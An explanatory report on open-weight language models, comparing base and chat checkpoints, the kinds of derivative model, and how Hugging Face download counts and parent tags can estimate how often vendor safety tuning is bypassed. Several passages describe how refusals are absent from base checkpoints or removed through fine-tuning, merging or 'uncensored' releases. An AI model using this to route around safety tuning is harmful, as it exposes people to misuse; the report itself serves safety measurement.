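# Where users of open-weight models start, and which safety measures reach them

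## Base checkpoints, chat checkpoints and where safety tuning sits

A language model is open-weight if anyone can download its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. The term applies whatever the licence permits, and whether or not the vendor (the organisation that trained and first released the model) has published the training data. People usually get the files from a model hub (a site that hosts models for download), the largest of which is Hugging Face. Once they have a copy, they can run it offline, train it further and share the result, and the vendor cannot recall the copy.

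Vendors build open-weight models in stages and do much of their safety work in a late one. They first pretrain a model to predict text, using a very large body of it. They then tune the model for chat, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Vendors often publish one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from before chat tuning and one from after it. For example, Alibaba's Qwen Team released Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in September 2024. Both models are old now, but well documented.

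### From pretraining to a chat checkpoint

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. At each position, the training program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more likely. Qwen Team's *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) reports 18 trillion tokens of pretraining text, up from 7 trillion for the previous generation. The weights at the end of this stage are the base checkpoint, in this case Qwen2.5-7B.

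A base checkpoint continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, like those on an exam sheet. In the model card, the description file that accompanies the weights, Qwen lists its base model's training stage as "Pretraining", advises against using the model for conversation and suggests that users train it further.

Chat tuning is everything the vendor does after pretraining to turn the base checkpoint into a chat checkpoint that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Qwen lists the training stage of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as "Pretraining & Post-training". The model has the same architecture as its base model, with 7.61 billion parameters in 28 layers, but different parameter values.

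The Qwen Team began with supervised training on more than a million prompts paired with good answers, and went through the set twice. The model is still trained to predict the next token, but the text is now a conversation. A chat template wraps each turn in special tokens that identify the speaker, and the model learns to write the assistant's turns. Most of the categories of examples the team describes concern ability, including mathematics, code, logic, tables, long answers and many languages.

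Preference training came next. The team sampled answers to questions in mathematics, coding, instruction following and logic, and built about 150,000 pairs, each matching an answer that passed its checks with one that failed. It then used direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the good answer relative to the bad one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before this step. In a last round, a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers labellers would prefer, scored eight sampled answers to each question. Training made the answers that scored above the average for that question more likely and the others less likely.

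Refusal training uses the same methods. A vendor can add harmful requests paired with refusals to the training data, or have the reward model score a refusal above a compliant reply. It is hard to tell how much of this went into Qwen2.5. The Qwen Team lists harmlessness as one of six criteria for labelling answers, along with truthfulness, helpfulness, conciseness, relevance and lack of bias, but describes no separate set of refusal examples. OpenAI is more explicit in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). It reports using deliberative alignment, in which a model learns to reason about written safety rules before it answers, to teach refusal across a wide range of content.

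A chat checkpoint contains the vendor's tuning, but that alone does not make it strict. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared official chat checkpoints and found large differences in how often they refused. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 complied with roughly 70% of the requests in a benchmark of clearly harmful ones. Because the vendors keep their alignment data private, the comparison could not separate the causes of these differences.

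Base checkpoints also refuse some harmful requests. *base llms refuse too*, a 2024 study posted on the forum LessWrong, put 100 harmful requests to three base models and found that they refused 48% on average, against 90% for the matching chat models. The study identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", and its prompts presented the exchange as a dialogue with an assistant, which makes a refusal a more likely continuation. Newer base models can have much higher refusal rates. In *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026), a Qwen base checkpoint refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, a Llama one 47.5% and a Ministral one 29.5%.

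Base models can show some safety behaviour, partly because vendors now filter pretraining text and mix in instructions and answers, some of them written by earlier chat models. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, linked refusal and compliance in a base model to different types of document in its training set. A person who starts from a base checkpoint therefore goes without the vendor's chat tuning but may still get some safety behaviour from pretraining.

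Model labels have also become less clear about the boundary between pre-training and post-training. Qwen describes Qwen3.5-9B-Base, from 2026, as "pre-trained only" in one place and lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training" in another. Qwen also trained the checkpoint on the chat template's marker tokens to make later fine-tuning more efficient. A developer who wanted a clean starting point asked on Qwen's discussion page whether the model had received any instruction tuning or safety alignment.

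### Why vendors publish both

Base and chat checkpoints suit different work. Raschka, in *base vs instruct vs reasoning model*, calls base checkpoints useful for research and further fine-tuning but usually inconvenient for a chat application. A company that wants to run its own full tuning programme would rather start from a base checkpoint than first undo someone else's tuning. Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts* recommends base models for prompting with worked examples, chat models for conversation, and either for fine-tuning.

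Users can't reliably tell a base checkpoint from a chat checkpoint by its name. In the Qwen2.5 generation, the bare name, Qwen2.5-7B, means the base checkpoint, and "-Instruct" marks the chat version. Qwen reversed this with its next generation. According to a later edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts*, "-Base" now marks the base checkpoint, and a name without that suffix means the model has had chat tuning. Qwen3.5-9B is therefore a chat checkpoint. The hosting company Fireworks nevertheless lists it under "Base model" in *Qwen3.5 9B* (2026), apparently meaning a model that customers can build on.

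Hugging Face uses "base" in a third way. Its "base_model" tag points to a model's parent, the model it was made from directly, and that parent can be a chat checkpoint. The sample entry in Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation, for example, lists Zephyr-7b-beta, a chat model. Below, "base checkpoint" always means the weights before chat tuning, and "parent" means the model listed in the tag.

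### What the four kinds of derivative do to the weights

A derivative is a published model made from another model. Hugging Face sorts derivatives into fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantised copies, and relies largely on uploaders to declare the parent model. A derivative's lineage is the chain of parents back to the first model. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, including a family tree of 146 derivatives that descend from a single IBM Granite model over five generations. Eighteen of these were made directly from IBM's model, 5 as fine-tunes and 13 as quantised copies, and only two of the fine-tunes had derivatives of their own.

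Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It adjusts the parent's weights in small steps, as pretraining did, and produces a complete new set of the same size. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the weights. A model fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct starts with the vendor's tuning, though later steps can erode it, whereas one fine-tuned from the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, has only the chat tuning that the fine-tuner supplied.

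An adapter is a small set of weights added to a parent model and trained while the parent's own weights stay fixed. In the most common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, to a fixed weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the inner width is 16, the thin matrices hold about 131,000 numbers against 16.8 million in W, or 0.8%. An adapter is useless without its parent, which is why *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a teaching guide, tells publishers to record the exact version they trained on. Adapters can also add safety behaviour. For *Qwen3.5 9B Base SafetyTuned*, APTO, a third party, used LoRA to train a Qwen base checkpoint on about 18,000 Japanese safety items, including refusals and examples meant to prevent needless refusals. APTO measured a fall of 13.7 percentage points in the model's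 violation rate, and noted that for a base model this training also served as a first round of instruction tuning.

A merge combines the weights of two or more models, normally ones that share an architecture and an ancestor. The simplest recipe takes an average, weight by weight. Suppose chat tuning shifted the base weights θ by an amount Δ, and someone else's fine-tuning of the same base shifted them by δ. The average of the two models is θ + Δ/2 + δ/2: half the vendor's change and half the other party's. No training takes place, and nothing guarantees that half the shift yields half the refusals. (Developers also say "merged" when they fold an adapter into its parent, saving W + BA as one ordinary file. Only one full model goes into that operation, so it does not count as a merge here.)

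Quantising stores the weights at lower precision so that a model fits on a smaller machine. The Qwen Team released Qwen2.5 at 16 bits per weight, which puts the 7B model at around 15 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight it would need a little under 4 gigabytes, with each weight rounded to one of 16 levels and neighbouring weights sharing a scaling factor. The actual saving is smaller because publishers often keep sensitive parts at their original precision. For example, confamnode's *Qwen3.5 9B quantized.w4a16* does this for the token embeddings, the image encoder and some attention layers. The rounding adds no new data and aims only to reduce size, so a quantised chat checkpoint starts with the vendor's tuning approximately intact. Vendors also publish quantised copies themselves, as the Qwen Team did for its chat models. OpenAI carried out gpt-oss's chat tuning with most of the weights already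 at 4.25 bits, so the original release of that family is itself quantised.

### Four routes to a running system

The plainest route is to download Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and run it as released. The vendor's tuning is present in full at the start.

The base checkpoint takes no more effort to run than the chat model. Qwen's Hugging Face page for the chat model offers ready-made commands that download the weights and start a local chat server. The page for the base model, Qwen2.5-7B, offers the same commands with the name changed. They include a sample question in chat format, even though Qwen uses that page to advise against conversational use. Someone who picks the shorter name by mistake gets a working system without Qwen's chat tuning.

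Whether a derivative has the vendor's safety tuning depends on its lineage and on what each person along it did. githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT* descends from Qwen2.5-7B through Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the vendor's tuning was present when the fine-tuning began. Its description file is empty, so a downloader learns little else. spiwar's *Model Card for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct* describes a model that has the same name as the vendor's chat model but is published under a different account and lists the base checkpoint as its parent. If that listing is correct, the model never had the vendor's chat tuning. Safety-removed models, often labelled "uncensored", started with the tuning, but their makers deliberately removed it so that they would refuse less than the parent.

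In the fourth route, the user downloads nothing. A third party runs the weights on its servers and sells or lends access through an API, an interface that other programs can call. Whether the vendor's tuning is present depends on what the host has loaded. The customer sees a model name and has to trust the host about which weights are behind it. NVIDIA offers Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which it did not develop, and lists "Unknown" for how the model's training data were collected and labelled. Featherless AI serves the chat checkpoint, *Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct*, at 8-bit precision and also lists the base checkpoint. Fireworks lets customers train LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-9B and deploy the result, which turns a hosted chat checkpoint into a hosted derivative.

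### Behaviour in the weights and filters around them

Refusals that a vendor trains into a model are part of the weights, so they come with the download. A company that serves its own model usually adds protections outside the weights. Programs may screen users' messages and check draft answers before they are sent, and staff can close the accounts of users who repeatedly make prohibited requests. These protections are part of the company's hosted service, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them. If a vendor publishes a filter separately, the downloader still has to install it and keep it on.

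In the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI says that developers will in some contexts need to add their own safeguards to match the system-level protections in its products. It also warns that determined attackers could remove the refusals by fine-tuning, and that OpenAI would have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. OpenAI called the document a model card instead of a system card because other people would build the systems that use gpt-oss.

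Qwen2.5's chat template inserts a default system message, a standing instruction at the top of the conversation, telling the model that it is Qwen and a helpful assistant. The message ships alongside the weights as ordinary text, so a user can rewrite it in seconds. Choices about pretraining data are much harder to undo. OpenAI filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of gpt-oss's pretraining text, and a downloader cannot switch that filtering off, though training on new data could put some of the knowledge back.

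In this report, bypass means any use of a model in which the vendor's chat tuning is absent or materially weakened, whether or not anyone intended it. The term covers both a researcher deliberately using a base checkpoint and a hobbyist using a merged model without knowing that it has lost half its refusals. How much of the use of open-weight models is bypass, and which safety measures still reach those users?

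## How downloads and model lineages are counted

Nobody can observe all use of open-weight models, since a downloaded copy can run offline. Researchers rely mainly on two public records on Hugging Face, the download counter on each model's page and the parent model that an uploader names when publishing a derivative. Both have gaps and biases that affect any estimate of bypass.

### What counts as a download

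According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the hub counts each request for a model's "query file" as one download, because a model's repository (its folder on the hub) can contain dozens of files. The default query file is config.json, a short text file that describes the model's architecture. Other formats have their own query files, such as adapter_config.json for adapters. In GGUF, a format common in desktop programs that run quantised models, every file counts, so someone who copies a whole repository with ten GGUF versions of a model adds ten downloads.

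Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which fetch a file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for details about it, such as its size. A program that checks whether its saved copy is current can therefore add a download without fetching any of the model. Hugging Face warns publishers in *Publisher Analytics* that it does not remove repeat downloads by the same user. It is stricter with datasets, and under the rules in *Datasets Download Stats* it counts all files that go to one IP address within five minutes as a single download.

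Automated software inflates download totals. Many software projects run tests every time a developer changes the code, and the tests for AI tools often load a small model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of vLLM, a program for serving language models. Its tests download the old model OPT-125M, although hardly anyone uses it. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) says that a model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. It attributes this partly to automated testing and partly to small models being cheaper to run.

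Other use adds little or nothing to download counts. A company that copies a model to its own servers once and then answers millions of requests may add a single download. Cloud services keep cached copies, and some users get their models from other hubs, such as ModelScope. Even downloads from Hugging Face can go uncounted. In the forum thread *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted*, a publisher reported that users' downloads did not register, but requests for a dummy config.yaml file did.

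The all-time totals can also fall. A user who recorded them daily reported in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026) that between 8 and 13 June 2026, Qwen3.5-4B's total fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by 10.4%. Hugging Face replied that it knew about the issue and was working on it. Until the company fixes it, estimating daily downloads by subtracting successive totals will sometimes give a negative number.

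### Two ways to correct the counts

Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at Hugging Face, used the company's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the hub, which accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. For many of their results, they also ignored downloads of models more than a year old. They argue that a better or more efficient version has usually appeared by then, and that much of the remaining traffic comes from outdated software that keeps loading the same files.

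Lambert and Brand had the narrower aim of comparing the main families of language models. They tracked about 1,500 models. Up to July 2025, they used download histories supplied by Hugging Face and removed abnormal spikes from the daily figures, using a threshold of 2.5 times the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the values). From August 2025, they added monthly increases from their own daily records, without that filter.

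These corrections can produce very different counts. Suppose a company's test system requests the config file of Qwen2.5-0.5B, released in September 2024, 200 times a day throughout 2026. The public counter rises by 200 a day. Longpre and colleagues' daily limit would reduce this to one download a day if the logs identified the company as a single user, and their age rule would reduce it to zero. Lambert and Brand's method would keep all 200, and their earlier filter would probably have missed this steady traffic too, because it targets spikes. If a second company downloads the same model once and serves it to a million customers, each method counts at most one download.

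The age rule probably also excludes some real use. Lambert and Brand found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each kept a share of about a tenth of new derivatives over a year in which few new models came out in either family. Developers were evidently still building on older checkpoints.

The studies also differ in how they treat repackaged models. When counting derivatives, Lambert and Brand leave out copies that others have converted to GGUF or to MLX, a format for Apple computers. That makes sense for measuring which models developers adapt, because conversion involves no new training, but many people run these copies on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues include them and find that three organisations that mostly repackage models, including image models, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads.

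The most useful download figure for estimating bypass is the ratio of base to chat downloads for checkpoints of the same size and release. Age and size affect both counts about equally, so the errors they cause partly cancel. Automated tests may still skew the ratio by loading one checkpoint far more often than the other.

### How researchers build a lineage

Researchers start from Hugging Face's parent tags. A fine-tune of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a tag that begins with "base_model:finetune:" and ends with the parent's name. Laufer and colleagues collected these tags through Hugging Face's API and linked each parent to its children. Linked models form a family. If no member is a merge, the family is a tree, in which every model except the first has exactly one parent.

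Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, did the same for the 1.82 million models on the hub on 25 June 2025. They found 540,838 derivatives with a declared parent, including one merge that listed 65 parents. They counted adapters as fine-tunes, and defined the root of a tree as a model that has derivatives but declares no parent. About 69% of all models had no recorded link to any other.

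An unlinked model may be original, or its uploader may have left the field blank. To find out how often uploaders do that, Chen and colleagues audited a random sample of 378 text-generation models from the most-downloaded tenth. Two researchers checked each model against developers' websites, code repositories and other documentation, and a third settled disagreements.

Of the 378 models, 177 had a declared parent, and 172 of those declarations were correct, a precision of 97.2%. The auditors found that 79 of the other 201 models were undeclared derivatives. Correct declarations therefore covered 172 of the 251 derivatives that were either correctly declared or undeclared, a recall of 68.5%. Sampling error alone makes the recall uncertain by about six percentage points either way.

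So a declared parent is usually right, but a missing one is only weak evidence that the model has no parent. Among popular text models, there are roughly 140 actual derivatives for every 100 declared. The audit did not cover rarely downloaded models, where the ratio could be quite different. It also does not show whether uploaders who omit the parent make different kinds of model from those who declare it, which matters more for estimating bypass than the overall ratio does.

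Some omissions are oversights, including by vendors. Google, for example, doesn't name the base checkpoint of its chat checkpoint gemma-2b-it. Other errors arise because Hugging Face offers only four types of relation, none of which fits a plain change of file format. For instance, mlx-community's converted copy of Qwen3-0.6B is tagged as a fine-tune, although nobody trained it further. Counts of fine-tunes therefore include some models that should behave almost the same as their parents.

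The longer a lineage is, the more likely it is to be missing a link. If uploaders omitted parents independently at the audited rate, both links in a two-step chain would be present about 47% of the time. Deletions also break chains. Over 17 weeks in 2025, Chen and colleagues found that users deleted an average of 127 parent models a week, which made about 528 descendants a week untraceable.

### Chat models inside a base checkpoint's tree

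Many vendors list a chat checkpoint on Hugging Face as a fine-tune of the base checkpoint, as Meta does with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B. This is accurate, but it puts everything developers build on the chat checkpoint in the base checkpoint's family tree.

The tree rooted at Llama-3.1-8B held 13,725 models in June 2025. At most 3,997 of them were direct derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, because it was not among the ten models with the most direct derivatives, and the tenth had 3,997. So at least 70% of the tree descends through some other model. Many of these models probably descend through Meta's own chat checkpoint, although the published totals don't show how many. The size of the tree therefore overstates the number of models that started without vendor chat tuning, by an unknown amount.

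For some of their results, Longpre and colleagues credit each download of a derivative to the model it came from, which raises the same problem. This works well for comparing Meta with Alibaba, since a vendor's base and chat checkpoints belong to the same company. It would be misleading for comparing the two checkpoints, because a download of a quantised chat model could be credited to the base model.

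A better method is to follow each derivative's chain of parents upwards and stop at the first checkpoint that a vendor released. A fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct then counts as starting from a chat checkpoint, and a fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B as starting from a base checkpoint. Lambert and Brand approximate this by counting only derivatives whose declared parent is on their list of tracked models. Their method misses later generations, such as a fine-tune of a hobbyist's fine-tune, because the parent would not normally be on the list.

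A model's tree can also undercount its derivatives. Because gemma-2b-it has no parent listed, its derivatives are not counted in the tree of the base checkpoint gemma-2b. Two vendors with identical patterns of use could therefore have trees of very different sizes, depending on how each filled in the parent field.

### Do bulk uploads explain Qwen1.5-0.5B?

Chen and colleagues count 32,497 direct derivatives of Qwen1.5-0.5B, a small base checkpoint from early 2024, more than for any other model in their data. They attribute its popularity to its small size and strong general abilities. Taken at face value, the count would suggest that developers start from base checkpoints very often.

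Lambert and Brand report an outlier in the number of new Qwen derivatives in June 2024 and attribute it mostly to spam that passed their filter of more than five downloads per derivative. This weakens their claim that Qwen became developers' leading choice of parent model as early as that month.

Individual uploads from the period look automated. On 20 June 2024 an account called jddllwqa published *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1718891200* and three more models with the same name except for the final number: 1718892848, 1718893215 and 1718894247. The numbers are Unix timestamps, which count seconds from the start of 1970, and the four span 51 minutes. The accounts DreamGallery, tundao, huhuhuhus and datek used the same naming pattern that June. The upload from datek, *Qwen-Qwen1.5-0.5B-1718155209*, is an adapter of about 3 megabytes. The practice continued for months and extended to another Qwen model.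 The most recent of the 411 models in van Eijk's account date from September 2024 and carry the name Qwen1.5-1.8B and a timestamp. None of those is listed with more than two downloads.

These examples show that the pattern exists, but not how much of the 32,497 it accounts for. The shape and growth of the trees give a broader test. The table uses Chen and colleagues' figures for tree size on 25 June 2025 and growth from 12 March to 2 July 2025.

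| Root of the tree | Models in tree | Direct derivatives | Growth over 17 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 32,554 | 32,497 | +25 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 30,617 | 30,580 | −32 |
| gemma-2b | 23,872 | 23,792 | −11 |
| FLUX.1-dev (images) | 32,325 | 32,173 | +10,071 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13,725 | at most 3,997 | +2,956 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 11,187 | at most 3,997 | +933 |

Almost nobody built further models on the derivatives of Qwen1.5-0.5B, as one would expect if a script had produced them. This is weak evidence by itself, because the tree of the image generator FLUX.1-dev is just as flat and was growing fast. The halt in the Qwen tree's growth is stronger evidence. It gained 25 models in 17 weeks, on a base of more than 32,000. Age can't fully explain this, because Mistral-7B-v0.1 is older and gained 933. The Qwen tree must have grown in an earlier burst that then stopped almost completely.

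Chen and colleagues classify 45.79% of the operations in the Qwen1.5-0.5B tree as quantisation, 52.34% as fine-tuning and 1.87% as merging. The quantisation share seems to conflict with this account, which suggests a mass of small adapters. But the three percentages match counts of 49, 56 and 2 out of 107, so they may describe only a small part of the tree.

Bulk uploads very probably account for most of the 32,497, and the Qwen1.5-1.8B tree looks the same. The exact share is unknown, but anyone could easily measure it by counting the names that end in a timestamp in the data Laufer and colleagues have published.

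Some of these uploads may not be spam. The training platform FLock's *training node guide* gives participants a script that fetches a task, fine-tunes gemma-2b and uploads the result to their Hugging Face account. A few hundred people running a similar script could fill a model tree without meaning to mislead anyone. No evidence connects FLock to the Qwen uploads.

These uploads distort counts of base-checkpoint use. Three base checkpoints, Qwen1.5-0.5B, Qwen1.5-1.8B and gemma-2b, together have 86,869 direct derivatives, or 16% of all those on record. An analyst can exclude these uploads or weight each derivative by its downloads, so that a model nobody downloaded counts for almost nothing.

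### What OpenRouter's token counts add

OpenRouter passes users' requests to companies that host models and records how many tokens each model processes. It therefore measures use directly, whereas Hugging Face counts requests for files. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand monthly figures for the ten open models with the most traffic.

Download counts and OpenRouter token data can differ sharply. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model, in December 2025. By January 2026 it accounted for 27.2% of the tokens in the OpenRouter data, with no comparable rise in downloads. Few people can run a model that large at home, and a handful of hosts can each download it once and serve everyone else. Lambert and Brand write that all the available usage data correlate strongly with downloads. The correlation holds for the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but less well for individual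 vendors. For example, DeepSeek leads on OpenRouter, while Qwen has several times as many downloads.

The monthly data covers only the top ten models. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share fell to zero by August 2025, but this means only that no Llama model made the list. People may still have been using Llama through OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter's data but decided against it because they judged its range of models and users too limited, and its figures skewed towards models that are not available through an API elsewhere.

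OpenRouter's figures also leave out people who run models on their own computers, companies that use their own servers, and customers who buy directly from a host. The first two groups have full control over the weights, so they can choose a base checkpoint, a merge or a model with its safeguards removed, even if no host offers it.

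## Which checkpoints people download and build on

Most people who download a vendor's open-weight model choose a chat checkpoint. In the best available lists of popular language models, base checkpoints account for about 9% of downloads. Including base checkpoints not popular enough to make those lists would raise that share to at most 26%. The evidence on what developers build on is more limited, and it shows much more about which model families they prefer than about whether they start from the base or chat version.

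### Sorting the 70 most-downloaded models

Lambert and Brand list the ten most-downloaded models in each of seven size bands, with totals as of 23 May 2026. The 70 entries add up to 2,352.8 million downloads. Lambert and Brand do not label the models as base or chat, so an analyst has to sort them by name and by each vendor's known practices.

A suffix such as "Instruct", "it", "chat" or "Thinking" marks a chat checkpoint. The meaning of a name without a suffix depends on the vendor's convention. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-0.5B are base checkpoints, but Qwen3-0.6B is a chat checkpoint because Qwen reversed its naming with that generation. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2.5 and the two gpt-oss models also lack a suffix and are chat-tuned. Florence-2-large and Florence-2-base fit neither class. They are small Microsoft models for tasks such as captioning images, and "base" refers to size.

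That leaves ten base checkpoints with 219.7 million downloads, or 9.3% of the total.

| Size (parameters) | Base checkpoints in the top ten | Their downloads (millions) | All downloads (millions) | Base share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1B | Qwen2.5-0.5B, t5gemma-b-b-prefixlm, pythia-160m, SmolLM2-135M | 65.0 | 298.9 | 21.7% |
| 1–5B | Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 844.4 | 6.2% |
| 7–9B | Meta-Llama-3-8B, Llama-2-7b-hf | 73.5 | 649.5 | 11.3% |
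| 10–50B | none | 0 | 275.8 | 0% |
| 50–100B | Meta-Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 86.9 | 3.9% |
| 100–250B | Mixtral-8x22B-v0.1 | 4.8 | 78.1 | 6.1% |
| 250B and over | Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | 119.2 | 17.3% |
| All | ten | 219.7 | 2,352.8 | 9.3% |

The Florence models have little effect on the base-checkpoint share, which is 9.5% if they are left out and 10.7% if they are counted as base checkpoints. Mistaking every plain Qwen3 or Qwen3.5 name for a base checkpoint would have a much larger effect, adding eight models and 316 million downloads and raising the share to 22.8%.

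Meta released five of the ten base checkpoints, and those five account for 68% of the base downloads. In the lists, base checkpoints make up 28% of Llama downloads but 1.6% of Qwen downloads, because Qwen2.5-0.5B is the only Qwen base checkpoint in a top ten.

The oddest entry is Llama-3.1-405B, with 20.6 million downloads against 3.9 million for its Instruct version. At 16 bits per weight, the model takes up about 810 gigabytes, so 20.6 million full copies would total more than 16 billion gigabytes. Most of these downloads are probably requests for the small config file, perhaps from a few automated systems that happen to use the base version. Without this entry, base models' overall share of downloads falls to 8.5%.

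### Comparing versions of the same model

The lists leave out any base checkpoint that ranked eleventh or lower in its size band, even if its chat version ranked first. Comparing the two versions of one release gets around part of this problem. If a base checkpoint is missing from a list, it should have no more downloads than the model in tenth place, which gives a ceiling. (This assumes that Lambert and Brand tracked it and did not drop it when they reviewed the lists.)

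| Release and size | Base (millions) | Chat (millions) | Base share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 20.6 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Llama-3-8B | 42.3 | 42.0 | 50% |
| Mixtral-8x22B-v0.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 44% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 52.4 | 68.6 | 43% |
| Llama-3-70B | 3.4 | 6.1 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 21.1 | 42.9 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | at most 39.4 | 89.4 | at most 31% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | at most 39.4 | 175.0 | at most 18% |
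| Qwen2.5-7B | at most 30.2 | 133.8 | at most 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | at most 30.2 | 152.4 | at most 17% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | at most 11.8 | 108.0 | at most 10% |

In the six pairs where both versions made the lists, base checkpoints received 46% of the combined downloads. That is far too high as a general estimate, because both versions make the lists only when the base version is unusually popular. For most of the top chat checkpoints, the base version has far fewer downloads.

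The same ceiling limits the base share for the whole set to 26%. About 25 of the chat checkpoints in the lists have a published base version that missed the top ten, and the share would reach 26% only if each of those base versions had as many downloads as the tenth-placed model in its band.

The missing base checkpoints can't all be that close to the cut-off. In August 2026, Qwen's page for the base checkpoint Qwen2.5-7B showed 683,940 downloads over the previous month. At that rate, the model would have had about 14 million downloads between its release and May 2026, which is less than half its ceiling and about 9% of the pair's downloads. If the other missing base checkpoints also had a little under half their ceilings, the overall share would be around 18%. This is a rough guess within the range of 9% to 26%, since it extrapolates from one month of downloads for one model.

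Naming may explain some of the variation. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen3-0.6B come from the same vendor and are nearly the same size, but the plain name refers to the base checkpoint in the older generation and the chat checkpoint in the newer one. The base share fell from 33% to at most 10% between them. People and scripts that pick the shortest name would produce a shift like this. Naming can't explain all of the variation, because Meta kept its convention between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B and the base share still fell from 50% to at most 17%.

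Vendors also limit which checkpoints people can download. OpenAI released only chat-tuned versions of gpt-oss, so none of that family's 106 million downloads in the lists could have been of a base checkpoint.

### What developers build on

Download counts don't show whether people ran a model unchanged or trained it further. Parent tags show which model a derivative was trained from, but only for derivatives that people publish. Base and instruct versions can be compared as starting points by counting the fine-tunes listed under Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same day. The Instruct version had about 3,000 in August 2026, but no count for the base version is available from that date, nor are same-date counts for a Llama or Gemma pair. Counts from different months would be misleading because developers publish around 200 new Qwen derivatives a day.

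How often developers start from base checkpoints rather than chat checkpoints remains unmeasured, and download totals can't settle it. Meta-Llama-3-70B, the least downloaded of the ten base checkpoints, has had 3.4 million downloads, more than the number of public models on Hugging Face. Even if base checkpoints made up a very small share of downloads, they could account for every published derivative many times over. Lambert and Brand count new derivatives by vendor but don't separate those built on base checkpoints from those built on chat checkpoints.

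Among derivatives of Qwen models, adapters seem to outnumber fine-tunes by more than three to one. Hugging Face's tags label about 94,000 of some 135,000 Qwen derivatives as adapters and 29,000 as fine-tunes, with most of the rest labelled as quantised copies. Meta's Llama models have more fine-tunes than adapters, about 21,000 compared with 13,000.

The bulk uploads of 2024 probably account for much of this difference. Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B together had about 63,000 direct derivatives in mid-2025, most of which look like the output of scripts. If nearly all of those are adapters and are still online, removing them leaves about 31,000 Qwen adapters, compared with 29,000 fine-tunes. Developers therefore seem to publish about as many adapters as full fine-tunes.

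Adapters also make the download figures harder to interpret. Some people download Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct only to run an adapter with it and never use the model as Alibaba released it.

### Why developers choose each starting point

Small projects usually do better starting from a chat checkpoint. Suppose a company wants a model that answers in the style of its 2,000 customer-support conversations. Three passes through them in batches of 16 take 375 training steps. A chat checkpoint can already take turns, follow a system message and stop when its answer is complete, so almost all of that training can go toward teaching it the company's tone and products.

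A base checkpoint would have to learn all of this from the same 375 steps. The special tokens that mark each speaker's turn can be especially hard to learn. If they were rare or absent in pretraining, their embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model) are close to random. A typical LoRA adapter leaves the embeddings fixed, so the model may never learn these tokens properly and may keep generating text past the end of its answer. Qwen trained the Qwen3.5 base checkpoints on these tokens, which removes part of this problem and makes a base checkpoint a more practical starting point for small projects.

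Larger projects have good reasons to start from the base model. For its base model Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen suggests further training through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback or continued pretraining.

Continued pretraining means training the model on a large amount of raw text, such as billions of tokens of case law or of a language it handles poorly. The text contains no assistant turns, so a chat checkpoint would gradually lose its chat behaviour. The developer would then have to tune the model for chat again, and would have gained little by starting from the vendor's chat version.

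In reinforcement learning, the model produces several answers to a question and training reinforces the better ones. If all the answers earn the same score, the model learns nothing from that question. Chat tuning tends to make a model's answers more alike, so the model has less to learn from. Researchers also want to know where an ability came from. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, by applying reinforcement learning directly to its own base checkpoint, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Because the model had seen no supervised reasoning examples after pretraining, DeepSeek could attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning. That would have been harder with another company's chat checkpoint, since outsiders rarely know what went into its tuning.

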